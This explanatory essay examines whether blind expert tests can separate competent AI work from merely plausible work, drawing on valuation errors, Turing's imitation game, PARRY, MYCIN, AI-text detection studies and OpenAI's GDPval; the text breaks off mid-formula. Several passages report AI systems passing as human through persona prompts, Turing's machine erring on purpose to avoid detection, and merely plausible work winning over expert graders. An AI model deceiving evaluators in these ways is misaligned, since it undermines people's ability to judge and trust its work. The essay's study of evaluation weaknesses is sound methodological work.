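# Can Expert Judges Tell Competent AI Work from Merely Plausible AI Work?

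## What a blind expert test is, and what competent and plausible mean

In a blind expert test, experts judge pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI system made them. AI companies and researchers use such tests to find out whether a system can do professional work. They give the same task to the system and to a human professional, remove the names from the two deliverables (the finished reports, spreadsheets, proofs or programs), and ask people who do that kind of work for a living to judge them. A good result is some evidence that the system is good at the job, and that evidence is stronger if the experts can tell work that is right from work that only looks right.

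Two unlabelled valuations of the same company might both be well laid out, with a forecast, a table of results and a sober paragraph about risk. Both forecast that the company will bring its owners €10 million in cash next year, and that this sum will then grow by 3% a year indefinitely, only keeping pace with inflation. To turn future money into a price today, a valuer discounts it, shrinking each year's sum by an interest rate that reflects the wait and the risk. Cash flows and interest rates can both be nominal, with expected inflation included, or real, with inflation left out. Investors in this company want a nominal return of 10%, or about 6.8% in real terms. The first valuer discounts the cash flows at 10% and arrives at €143 million, while the second discounts the same cash flows at 6.8% and arrives at €263 million.

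The second figure is wrong because its author included inflation in the cash flows but not in the discount rate. This error alone adds 84% to the price. Damodaran (2015), who teaches finance at New York University, says that if the cash flows include expected inflation, the discount rate must include the same inflation. But the second valuation need not look odd, because 6.8% is an ordinary discount rate.

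*75 Common and Uncommon Errors in Company Valuation* (Fernández, 2003) lists mixing real and nominal figures among the most common errors in valuations by analysts, banks and consultants. In one example, a major European investment bank valued a Ukrainian company at €71 million in 2001. The bank had discounted real cash flows at a nominal rate, which made the value too low, and had also used the wrong formula for the discount rate. Correcting the formula raised the value to €82 million, and correcting the inflation mismatch as well raised it to €106.5 million, both based on the bank's own cash flow forecasts.

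In a worse case from the same collection, a consulting firm valued a manufacturing company's shares at $6,561 million. Fernández remarks that the valuation "may sound all right". In the last year of the forecast, the company would spend $361 million on plant and equipment while its existing plant and equipment lost $1,342 million in value. The consultants assumed that this would continue forever, but within three more years the book value of the plant and equipment would be negative. When Fernández corrected that assumption, the value of the shares fell to $556 million. A reader could have caught the error using the figures in the consultants' own table. Fernández and Bilan (2013) later published a longer list, *110 Common Errors in Company Valuations*. They collected errors and did not sample valuations, so their work can't be used to estimate an error rate, but it does show that trained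 people produce valuations like the €263 million one and give them to clients.

Work is competent if it meets the criterion, the independent standard or result that shows whether the work was good. A competent valuation is correct and does its job when somebody uses it to set a price. Work is plausible if it has the visible features that experts associate with competence, whether or not it meets the criterion. The €143 million valuation is both competent and plausible, while the €263 million one is merely plausible. A cue is a visible feature from which a judge infers quality, and some cues are much more reliable than others. Tidy tables and fluent use of the trade's vocabulary are weak cues, because a person or a machine can produce both without getting the sum right. The 6.8% beside cash flows that grow with inflation is a nearly decisive cue, but only for a judge who compares the two.

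The criterion is often less clear-cut than a rule about inflation. One candidate is the price a company later sells for. Fernández reports that a consulting firm valued a soft-drinks bottler at €21.6 million, and the shares sold for €5 million after long negotiations. That gap could suggest a bad valuation, but a sale price also depends on who was bargaining and how badly they wanted a deal. Fernández lists confusing value with price as a common error.

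### What blinding does

Experts' opinions about AI can affect the marks they give. An expert who knows that AI wrote one of the valuations may look harder for faults in it, or may be so impressed that AI could write it that they overlook its faults. An expert who fears losing their job to AI has a further reason to mark harshly. Hiding which valuation AI wrote removes these influences, at least as long as the style doesn't reveal it.

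The British mathematician Alan Turing designed the best-known test of machine intelligence around this idea. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wanted the answers typewritten so that tone of voice could not help the questioner, and the machine hidden so that nobody would penalise it for lacking a human body. He attributed the prejudice against machines to people's wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and thought intellectual people might feel this most strongly because they value thinking most highly. If he was right, blinding is more important for experts than for most other judges.

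Blinding doesn't make judges better at finding errors. A finance expert who would miss the mismatched interest rate when told who wrote the valuation will also miss it when not told. Blinding may also remove useful information along with prejudice. If a particular AI system often muddles real and nominal rates, a judge who knew the valuation came from that system would check the rate first, but a blinded judge has no reason to.

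### From Turing's game to expert judges

Turing called the test the imitation game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. The machine tries to mislead the questioner, and the person tries to help. In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In a 1952 radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone questioner with a jury that had to judge a number of times, sometimes questioning a real man instead of a machine.

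Turing's imitation game rewards resemblance to a human, which isn't the same as correctness. One of his specimen questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about thirty seconds, the answer given is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would expose it. A wrong answer can therefore count in the machine's favour. That isn't a defect in a test of whether a machine can think, but it would be in a test of whether a machine can do accounting.

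A well-known objection to Turing's game has less force when the question is whether a machine is competent rather than whether it thinks. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland discusses Claude Shannon and John McCarthy's 1956 argument that a machine could in principle store a reply to every possible exchange and so pass without thinking. Copeland answers that no such machine could exist in the actual world. But an employer would hardly care whether the machine thinks. If it looked up the correct valuation in a giant table every time, it would be doing competent work. The employer should worry about a machine that gives wrong valuations without the judges noticing.

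In Turing's test, the questioner was an ordinary person who could ask about anything. Psychiatrists tried a specialist version in the 1970s with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered programs built on large stores of specialist knowledge, proposed a far more demanding version in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003). He argued that Turing's test mostly measures breadth, and he wanted to measure the quality of reasoning instead, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me".

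The organisers choose three fields from science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies plays against the computer, and another member from the same field judges without knowing which player is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The players can keep to the stiff technical language of the field, so that a computer doesn't fail for being bad at small talk. The computer passes if one of the three judges can't reliably tell it from the human, even if the other two can.

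Feigenbaum pointed out that a machine far more intelligent than any human would fail this test, because the judge would recognise it at once from solutions and theories that no human had reached. In 2024 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser suggested a variant in which the machine wins if it is the respondent the judges prefer, so being recognisably better no longer counts against it.

Two sorts of blind test come out of this history. In an identification test, judges try to identify which work the machine made. In a preference test, they choose the better of two or more pieces of work. OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI deliverables with those of working professionals, is a recent example of a preference test. These tests are usually scored by win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges rate the AI's work above the human's, though some reports also count ties. A preference test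 is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it records only which work the judges thought was better, so the €263 million valuation can win if its risk section reads well.

Many tests of finished work also leave out the questions that Turing's and Feigenbaum's judges could ask, and give judges only a document and a scoring form. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which examiners use to discover whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Asking "Why 6.8%?" might well have discredited the second valuation.

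### Why rely on experts at all

A client who commissions a valuation reads it, or pays somebody to read it, and then decides whether to believe it. Employers hire and promote on the same basis. A blind test therefore gives a company fairly direct evidence of whether an AI system's work would satisfy its customers, because they will judge the work in roughly the same way. Fairness is another reason to use such a test. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot interprets Turing's 1952 broadcast as saying that we shouldn't hold computers to a higher standard than people. We credit other people with thought after ordinary dealings with them, without looking inside their heads.

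Much professional work has no answer key. Fernández reproduces a decision by a Spanish court of arbitration that had to value a small telecommunications company, Telecosin. The firm claiming the right to buy 44% of it had submitted a valuation of €28.6 million for the whole company, mainly by applying the price-to-sales ratio from another deal to Telecosin's forecast sales. The arbitrators admitted that "it is impossible to arrive at a precise figure", but they could see that this method was bad and rejected it. They turned instead to an expert witness's discounted cash flows under four scenarios and settled on €2.4 million. Nobody could look up the true value, yet expert inspection gave the arbitrators a reason to reject a figure about twelve times higher than the one they chose. Any replacement for expert judgment would have to work in cases like this.

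Mitropolsky (2026) offers a more theoretical defence in *What is Intelligence?*, a post on an MIT laboratory's blog. Mitropolsky argues that a judge can only ever observe from outside, so if no observation can distinguish two things, the judge has no reason to treat them differently. The model for this argument is the pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output no computer with limited resources can distinguish from true randomness. Its numbers are as good as random for any practical task, because if a task went differently with them, that difference would distinguish them from random numbers.

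### What a pass leaves open

The comparison with random numbers also shows a limit of blind expert tests. The guarantee for a pseudorandom generator covers every efficient test that anyone could run, while a blind expert test covers only the judges who took part, for as long as they looked. Mitropolsky concedes in passing that an imitation which fools a judge shows equal ability only to the extent that the judge can evaluate it. So a pass means that these judges found no difference in the time they had, though somebody who buys the company for €263 million will find one.

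A test with few rounds is even more likely to find "no difference". Suppose one of Feigenbaum's judges picks out the machine in seven rounds of ten. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in six, so the organisers couldn't call the judge reliable, and the machine might pass even if the judge had noticed a real difference. The human's work may also be faulty. If the professional and the machine both get their interest rates wrong, the judges can be right that the two valuations are equally good, even though a client should use neither.

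How far a verdict deserves trust depends on its reliability, validity and calibration, and on whether the judges share a bias. Suppose five finance experts compare the two valuations, a machine made the €263 million one, and four of the five prefer it, each 95% sure. The machine's win rate is 80%. Reliability is how closely judges agree with each other, or one judge with their own earlier verdict, and it looks respectable here because four of the five agree. Validity is how closely judgments match the criterion, and it is very low because those four chose the valuation with the error in it. Calibration is how well judges' confidence matches how often they are right. Well-calibrated judges who say they are 95% sure are right about 95 times in 100, but these four were sure and wrong. If they all went wrong because the same polished table impressed them, they have a shared bias, which is an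 error that judges make in the same direction and that their agreement therefore can't reveal.

Reliability is easy to measure because it only requires a second judge. Validity is harder to measure because it requires a criterion to check judgments against, and nobody has one readily available for much of the work people consult experts about.

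## Asking experts which work the machine made

In an identification test, judges see unlabelled human and AI work in random order, one piece at a time or in pairs, and say which pieces they think the machine made. The organisers then compare the number of correct answers with what guessing would produce. If the machine made half the pieces, a judge who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time.

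Somebody who answered 100 questions by tossing a coin would get 59 or more right about 4% of the time. The probability that guessing alone would do at least this well is called the p-value. Researchers usually stop attributing a result to luck when the p-value is below 5%, so 59 out of 100 is about the lowest score that counts as evidence that the judges noticed a difference.

The organisers also have to watch for judges who favour one answer. A judge who says "machine" every time identifies all the AI work, even if they can't tell it from human work. The organisers therefore need to check whether judges say "machine" more often about the machine's work than about the human's.

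### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist working in Stanford's computer science department, built PARRY, the imitation paranoid patient, in the early 1970s. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?*, explain how it worked. PARRY searched each sentence the interviewer typed for word patterns and classified the sentence as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" counted as malevolent and "I believe what you say" as benevolent. The program kept three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust.

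PARRY then used the topic and the three numbers to select a reply from lists its makers had written. If anger was high and the other two were moderate, it might select a hostile reply such as "Do you know what you are doing?" When it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or started a new one. A strong version expressed delusions about the Mafia, while a weak version expressed only suspicion.

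Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview in each pair was with a computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. The psychiatrists may have known too little about computers, so the researchers sent the same transcripts to 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right, so neither group did better than chance.

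These psychiatrists could recognise paranoia. In *Validation* (1974), a draft book chapter, Colby describes an earlier test in which 33 psychiatrists read transcripts and rated how paranoid each patient was. They gave a zero to nearly all the interviews with non-paranoid patients. They also rated the strong version of PARRY as more paranoid than the real patients and the weak version as less paranoid, as Colby had intended.

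But their knowledge of paranoia may have made the program's failures harder to see. When one interviewer asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, it replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow, but suggested that the patient had become "so defensive about the underworld he's decided not to answer directly". That was a reasonable explanation for a patient in a psychiatric hospital, though a computer scientist might have concluded that a program hadn't understood the question.

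Colby then built RANDOM-PARRY, which replied with PARRY's sentences picked at random, regardless of what the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and Colby sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered the question about which was the machine, 34 were right, or about half, so RANDOM-PARRY had passed the same test as PARRY.

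So PARRY's pass was very weak evidence that its rules about fear, anger and mistrust captured anything about paranoia, because RANDOM-PARRY did just as well without using those rules to choose its replies. The sentences Colby's team had written were probably enough to make a short transcript plausible.

Psychiatrists did see a difference when Colby asked a different question. He sent transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked them to rate the replies on qualities such as anger, delusions and failure to understand language. They rated PARRY significantly higher than the patients on failure to understand, disordered thinking and bizarreness, and RANDOM-PARRY higher still. Psychiatrists asked to pick out the machine hadn't managed to use its poor understanding as a clue. Colby concluded in *Validation* that asking which one is the machine is too weak a test. Heiser, Colby and colleagues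 followed in 1979 with *Can Psychiatrists Distinguish a Computer Simulation of Paranoia from the Real Thing?*, whose subtitle refers to "the limitations of Turing-like tests".

The test is also easier for a program to pass when judges read someone else's interview instead of conducting their own. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could question it themselves.

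### Recent tests

Modern systems are far more capable than PARRY, and researchers have tried to improve the tests too. In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could write exam questions in undergraduate game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. The three Northwestern University economists collected about 150 questions from courses at five American universities and generated more than 100 with each of two prompts. The short prompt listed the topics and included a requirement that the questions be original. The long one was 277 lines and included a warning that an expert would try to identify GPT-5's work.

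The economists wanted to test the content of the questions rather than the prose, so they had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reword every question, including the human-written ones, in a uniform style. Gemini also wrote all the solutions. The judges were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a game theory course. Each classified 40 questions, with or without solutions, and earned 50 cents for every correct answer.

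On average, the 67 judges were right 50.9% of the time. The best scored 70% and the worst 30%, which is about the spread you would expect if they had all guessed at random. The PhD students did no better than the undergraduates. Judges labelled 56.9% of the human-written questions and 55.0% of GPT-5's as "human", so they leaned towards "human" in both cases.

Golub and colleagues nevertheless argue that the judges as a group detected a faint difference. They pooled all 2,680 answers, shuffled the labels 10,000 times, and found that the real labels gave a higher score than nearly all the shuffled ones (p = 0.014). Among answers from judges who had seen solutions and felt at least moderately confident, accuracy rose to 53.4% (p = 0.0006).

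The evidence for this is weaker than those p-values suggest. The shuffled labels produced an average score of 48.8%, not the expected 50% or so. Judges who say "human" 56% of the time would score 48.8% if only 40% of the questions were human, but about half of the questions these judges saw were human. Against a benchmark of 50%, guessers would match the pooled score nearly one time in five. The 53.4% is harder to dismiss, since guessers would reach it only about one time in fifty, but it is also the best of several subgroup results.

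Better evidence that the questions differed comes from a simple statistical model, which the economists trained on nine features a computer can count, such as the number of words and equations. It correctly identified the source of 67% to 70% of the questions it hadn't been trained on. The most consistent predictor was the length of the solution relative to the question. Solutions to the human questions had 2.27 words for every word of the question, compared with 1.96 for questions GPT-5 wrote from the short prompt and 1.66 for those from the long one. The professors' questions seem to require more reasoning relative to their setup.

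The judges may have missed this because they were in a hurry. The median answer took 30 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the material, let alone work through it. The questions averaged roughly 150 to 190 words, and some judges also saw solutions of about 300 words. The study also doesn't show which questions were better for students, because Golub and colleagues chose to measure whether people could tell the questions apart, not how good they were.

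Many studies of other kinds of work have found similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but most results were near chance, especially for text. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full academic manuscripts 54% of the time, and medical school admissions readers were right about personal statements 56% of the time. Average accuracy was 58% across the studies of text used to judge an author's ability, such as applications, essays and manuscripts.

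The extreme results in this review should be interpreted with care. The 28% comes from 20 English instructors trying to spot machine translations. It covers only the translations a machine had made, so it could reflect a habit of answering "human". The 100% comes from only two poetry critics. However, two other raters, who assessed applicants to a physical therapy programme, identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, so some professionals can identify AI writing very accurately. What judges know beforehand can also matter. In a study of typed conversations, participants who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

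The largest recent test is in Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), concludes that current systems are approaching the ability to impersonate people convincingly. But the six tasks included captioning pictures, associating words and estimating colours. There is no correct word to associate with "dog", so resemblance to people is a sensible measure for that task. It would be a poor measure of work that can be right or wrong, such as a tax return.

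### Judges who know AI writing

Some readers can identify AI writing far better than chance. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), paid readers judged whether AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles and explained why. Five of them often used AI for their own writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article. They did well even when the researchers had used paraphrasing and other tricks to disguise the AI text.

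These readers relied heavily on vocabulary that AI systems overuse, and also noticed formality, a lack of originality, and differences in clarity. That helps explain why the game theory judges did so much worse, since Gemini had given every question the same vocabulary and tone. It also suggests that knowing a subject and knowing what AI prose looks like are separate skills, as a surgeon may have read thousands of manuscripts but very little that ChatGPT wrote.

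But a reader who recognises AI prose hasn't necessarily found an error in the work. Suppose an AI system writes the correct €143 million valuation but uses a few phrases typical of AI. A frequent ChatGPT user will spot them at once, and the system will fail the identification test even though a client could safely use its valuation. If the system instead writes the incorrect €263 million valuation in the style of a human analyst, it may pass.

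Some clues that may help people guess who wrote an argument, such as typos, have very little to do with whether the argument is sound. A Google DeepMind publication, *A moral Turing test*, describes experiments in which participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Length, typos, first-person pronouns and the language of costs and benefits all influenced their guesses.

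Participants were also less likely to agree with a justification if they believed AI had written it, whether or not it had. So judges who think they recognise AI's style can still show the prejudice that blinding is supposed to remove. This affects preference tests too, including GDPval, whose blinding is incomplete.

A developer can change the style without improving the work. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study published in May 2026 in which judges chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then picked the one they thought was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had given it a carefully written personality. Models were more convincing when instructed to act like ordinary people rather than polished assistants, though such instructions don't give a model any new knowledge. Jones, one of the researchers,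 calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego Today's *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing test*.

Bad work can also pass because the human work beside it is no better. One of the studies Ramos reviewed used essays in the style of 17-year-old pupils. Sixty trainee teachers classified them as human or AI-written with 49.9% accuracy. At best, that shows AI can write an essay like a 17-year-old's.

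### When "no significant difference" means very little

Researchers often report that judges "could not distinguish" two kinds of work when their score wasn't significantly different from 50%. This result can mean that the judges couldn't tell the difference, or that the study was too small to show whether they could.

Suppose judges give 100 independent answers and get 50 right. Their score is what random guessing would produce on average, but it is only an estimate of how well such judges would do on many more questions. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one test to another, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, so it runs from about 40% to 60%. The result therefore doesn't rule out that such judges are right 58% of the time.

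Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. If judges' true accuracy is 55%, a test with 100 guesses has only about a 24% chance of reaching the 59 correct answers needed for significance. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 620 guesses. An accuracy of 55% could still matter. Judges would score 55% if they recognised one piece in ten with certainty and guessed at the rest, and the pieces they recognised might be the ones with disastrous mistakes.

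The PARRY test was much too small to support a claim that psychiatrists couldn't tell PARRY from a human patient. The judges got 21 of 41 right, and Colby and Hilf calculated a 95% interval of about 36% to 66%. If psychiatrists in general could have identified PARRY 60% of the time, a test this size would have failed to detect that ability nearly three times in four. Even these figures overstate the test's precision, because they treat the 41 guesses as independent. The transcripts came from only eight pairs of interviews, and according to *Validation* there were only three human patients, one of whom took part six times, so one unusually robotic patient could have misled many judges.

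In the review by Ramos, small samples make it hard to conclude either that experts can spot AI work or that they can't. In one study, six athletes and coaches tried to tell AI-written half-marathon training plans from an expert's. They were right about 67% of the time, and the researchers concluded that even professional coaches often can't tell. With six people, the interval runs from roughly 30% to 90%, so the study is weak evidence either way. Ramos also calculated intervals from the number of raters instead of the number of guesses, which makes the near-perfect scores of the two physical therapy raters look compatible with chance. Those scores are good evidence that the two raters could spot the AI statements, but not of how well admissions staff in general would do.

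An equivalence test is a better way to support a claim that judges can't tell which work the machine made. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there's no difference, which is hard to reject with a small study. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a difference big enough to matter, and the organisers have to collect enough evidence to reject it.

Researchers first choose a margin, the largest departure from chance they are willing to ignore. They might decide that accuracy between 45% and 55% is close enough. Then they test whether accuracy is significantly above 45% and, separately, whether it is significantly below 55%. They can claim equivalence to chance only if both tests succeed. If each test allows a 5% risk of error, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

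The lower limit exists because very low accuracy also shows that judges noticed something. The judges who picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time were right only 27% of the time, because they responded to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people but misread it.

With 50 correct out of 100, the 90% interval runs from about 42% to 58%, which fails with a margin of 5 points and passes with a margin of 10. Organisers should set the margin before they collect the data, because someone who looked at the results first could choose 10 and announce that the judges couldn't tell. The margin should depend on how much harm a missed difference would do. A company that uses AI to write birthday cards can accept a wide margin, but a hospital that uses it to write radiology reports probably can't. A narrower margin requires more guesses. With a margin of 5 points, the organisers would need about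 860 independent guesses for an 80% chance of passing, even if the judges couldn't tell.

The game theory study was large enough to test whether judges' accuracy was close to chance. Its 67 judges averaged 50.9%, with a 90% interval of about 49% to 53%, though that interval doesn't account for different judges seeing some of the same questions. Golub and colleagues didn't set a margin or run an equivalence test, but GPT-5's questions would have comfortably passed one with a margin of 5 points. A statistical model that mostly counted words and equations could still identify the source of about two questions in three.

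## Asking experts which work is better

In the 1970s, while Colby was asking psychiatrists to pick out PARRY, another group at Stanford was testing MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. Its makers wanted to know whether its prescriptions were as good as a specialist's, not whether it could pass for a doctor, so they asked specialists whether they approved of each prescription without telling them who had written it.

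### MYCIN

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret, partly because it wasn't blind and partly because the specialists disagreed about the right treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blind test on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to start treating meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism responsible, so they choose drugs that cover the most likely ones.

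A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one viral, one fungal, one tuberculous and one other bacterial infection. MYCIN and eight people from Stanford prescribed treatment from the same case summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They had unlimited time and could look things up. Counting the treatment the hospital had given, each case had ten prescriptions.

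Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the judges didn't know that a computer program had written some of them. For each case, they first wrote their own prescription, then marked each of the ten as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. So every judge had worked through the problem before judging anyone else's answer, which the game theory judges can hardly have done in their 30-second guesses.

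| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" or "equivalent" | Cases (of 10) where most judges approved | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
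| Faculty member 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% is a better mark than it looks on its own, because the judges approved of only 55.5% of the faculty specialists' prescriptions, even though three of those five specialists were qualified to be judges themselves. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four judges prescribed penicillin with a second drug and marked MYCIN's prescription as unacceptable, so no prescription could have satisfied all eight.

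MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the student's score of 30% may account for much of it, and it isn't evidence that MYCIN was better than the specialists. They concluded that MYCIN "compares favorably" with the specialists, and ten cases can't support a much stronger claim.

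The last column of the table shows a separate check, in which the researchers tested whether each prescription would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually identified. MYCIN never missed an organism. Among the humans other than the student, the judges' approval did not predict who would miss one. Faculty member 1 had the highest approval of any human and missed an organism, while faculty member 5 had the lowest of any specialist and missed none. This is weak evidence, because five of the seven misses came from a single case of tuberculosis.

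Covering the organism isn't a perfect criterion either, because a doctor can meet it by prescribing too many drugs. The hospital's own doctors always covered the organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those the patient needed only one or none. Unnecessary antibiotics have side effects and can let other infections take hold. The judges could object to overprescribing, which the laboratory result couldn't show, so Yu and colleagues had good reason to use both measures.

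### How GDPval works

GDPval's judges compare pieces of work with each other, rather than with a standard of acceptability as MYCIN's judges did. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the test at OpenAI and describe it in *GDPval*. It covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and from each sector chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mainly on a computer.

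They then recruited people from those occupations to write the tasks. Applicants needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten wrote tasks for the full set. Each task consists of a request based on the expert's real work, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced in response. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.

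The full set has 1,320 tasks. The published scores come from a subset of 220, five per occupation, which OpenAI has released. Professionals needed nearly seven hours on average to complete a task in this subset.

To grade a model, experts from the relevant occupation read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained their ranking. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of nine gradings per task and 1,980 per model. Two experts grading the same work agreed 71% of the time, so the verdict depended partly on the grader.

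The judges are serious and have enough time to check a calculation. But the number of gradings is less impressive than it looks, because they cover only 220 tasks, and the score for a single occupation depends on five of them.

The blinding was incomplete because OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who noticed these habits could have let their opinions about AI affect their grades.

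The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. The request contains everything the model needs, and the model submits its work without asking questions. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. Models also won more often on tasks that take a professional under two hours than on longer ones. A good score is therefore evidence about self-contained work with clear instructions, which is easier than working for a client who can't explain what they want.

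### Wins and ties

The best model in the original study was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of gradings.

Suppose experts make 100 comparisons and the AI wins 40, loses 40 and ties 20. Its win rate is 40%, and its rate of wins or ties is 60%. The human's rates are the same, so the 60% doesn't mean the AI is ahead. When ties count in full, two equally good workers each score 50% plus half the share of ties. A model that scores 50% on this measure is therefore behind the human, unless the experts never call a tie.

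Without knowing the number of ties, a reader can work out only how often the human won, which was 52.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.1. A tie also doesn't guarantee that the work was good, since an expert can call a tie between two bad spreadsheets.

Judging by the reasons graders gave, GPT-5 did best on accuracy, which included following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and came first overall. That could be reasonable, since a client pays for slides they can show to other people, and GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, some of them glaring. A prompt focused mainly on checking formatting raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. But a preference test combines accuracy and appearance into one verdict, and each grader decides how much weight to give each. Someone who only wanted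 the right number would have had reason to choose GPT-5.

### How bad the losing work was

A loss in GDPval can mean that the model left out a helpful detail or that it recommended fraud. To find out how serious the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. These experts could rate it "catastrophic" (harmful or dangerously wrong if used, as with a wrong diagnosis), "bad" (unfit for use but not dangerous), or "acceptable but subpar" (usable but weaker than the human's). They could also overrule the first grader and say that GPT-5's work was better.

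About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, they reversed the first verdict. The rest, a little under half, were "acceptable but subpar".

GPT-5's reported win rate is 39%, so it lost at most 61% of the time. If 29% of those losses were unusable, that is up to about 18% of all its work, and the catastrophic failures come to nearly 2%, or about one deliverable in 55. A company might accept the 18% if somebody checks the work before it goes out, but one dangerous deliverable in 55 would be alarming in a hospital pharmacy.

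The categories refer to "the model completion" and to the original grader, which suggests that the second group of experts knew they were judging a model's work and that it had already lost. The researchers didn't have experts categorize the human deliverables that lost to GPT-5, so we don't know whether professionals do better than one in 55. The investment bank's valuation of the Ukrainian company would have counted against the professionals.

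More importantly, the experts reconsidered only work that had lost. If GPT-5 had produced the €263 million valuation and the first grader had preferred it to the correct one, GPT-5's work would have counted as a win, and no second expert would have looked at it. This method can measure the severity of the failures graders noticed, but some of the wins may be merely plausible work.

The win rate doesn't measure how serious the errors in the losing work are. Two AI systems could each produce 100 company valuations and lose to the human 15 times, which would give them the same win rate. The first system's 15 losing valuations might all be correct but short on detail. The second system's might include 14 like that and the valuation that puts a €143 million company at €263 million. A buyer who trusted that valuation would overpay by €120 million, an average of €1.2 million for each valuation the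 system produced.

Patwardhan and colleagues used win rates to estimate how much time AI could save, which shows why this matters in practice. They imagined a professional who has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

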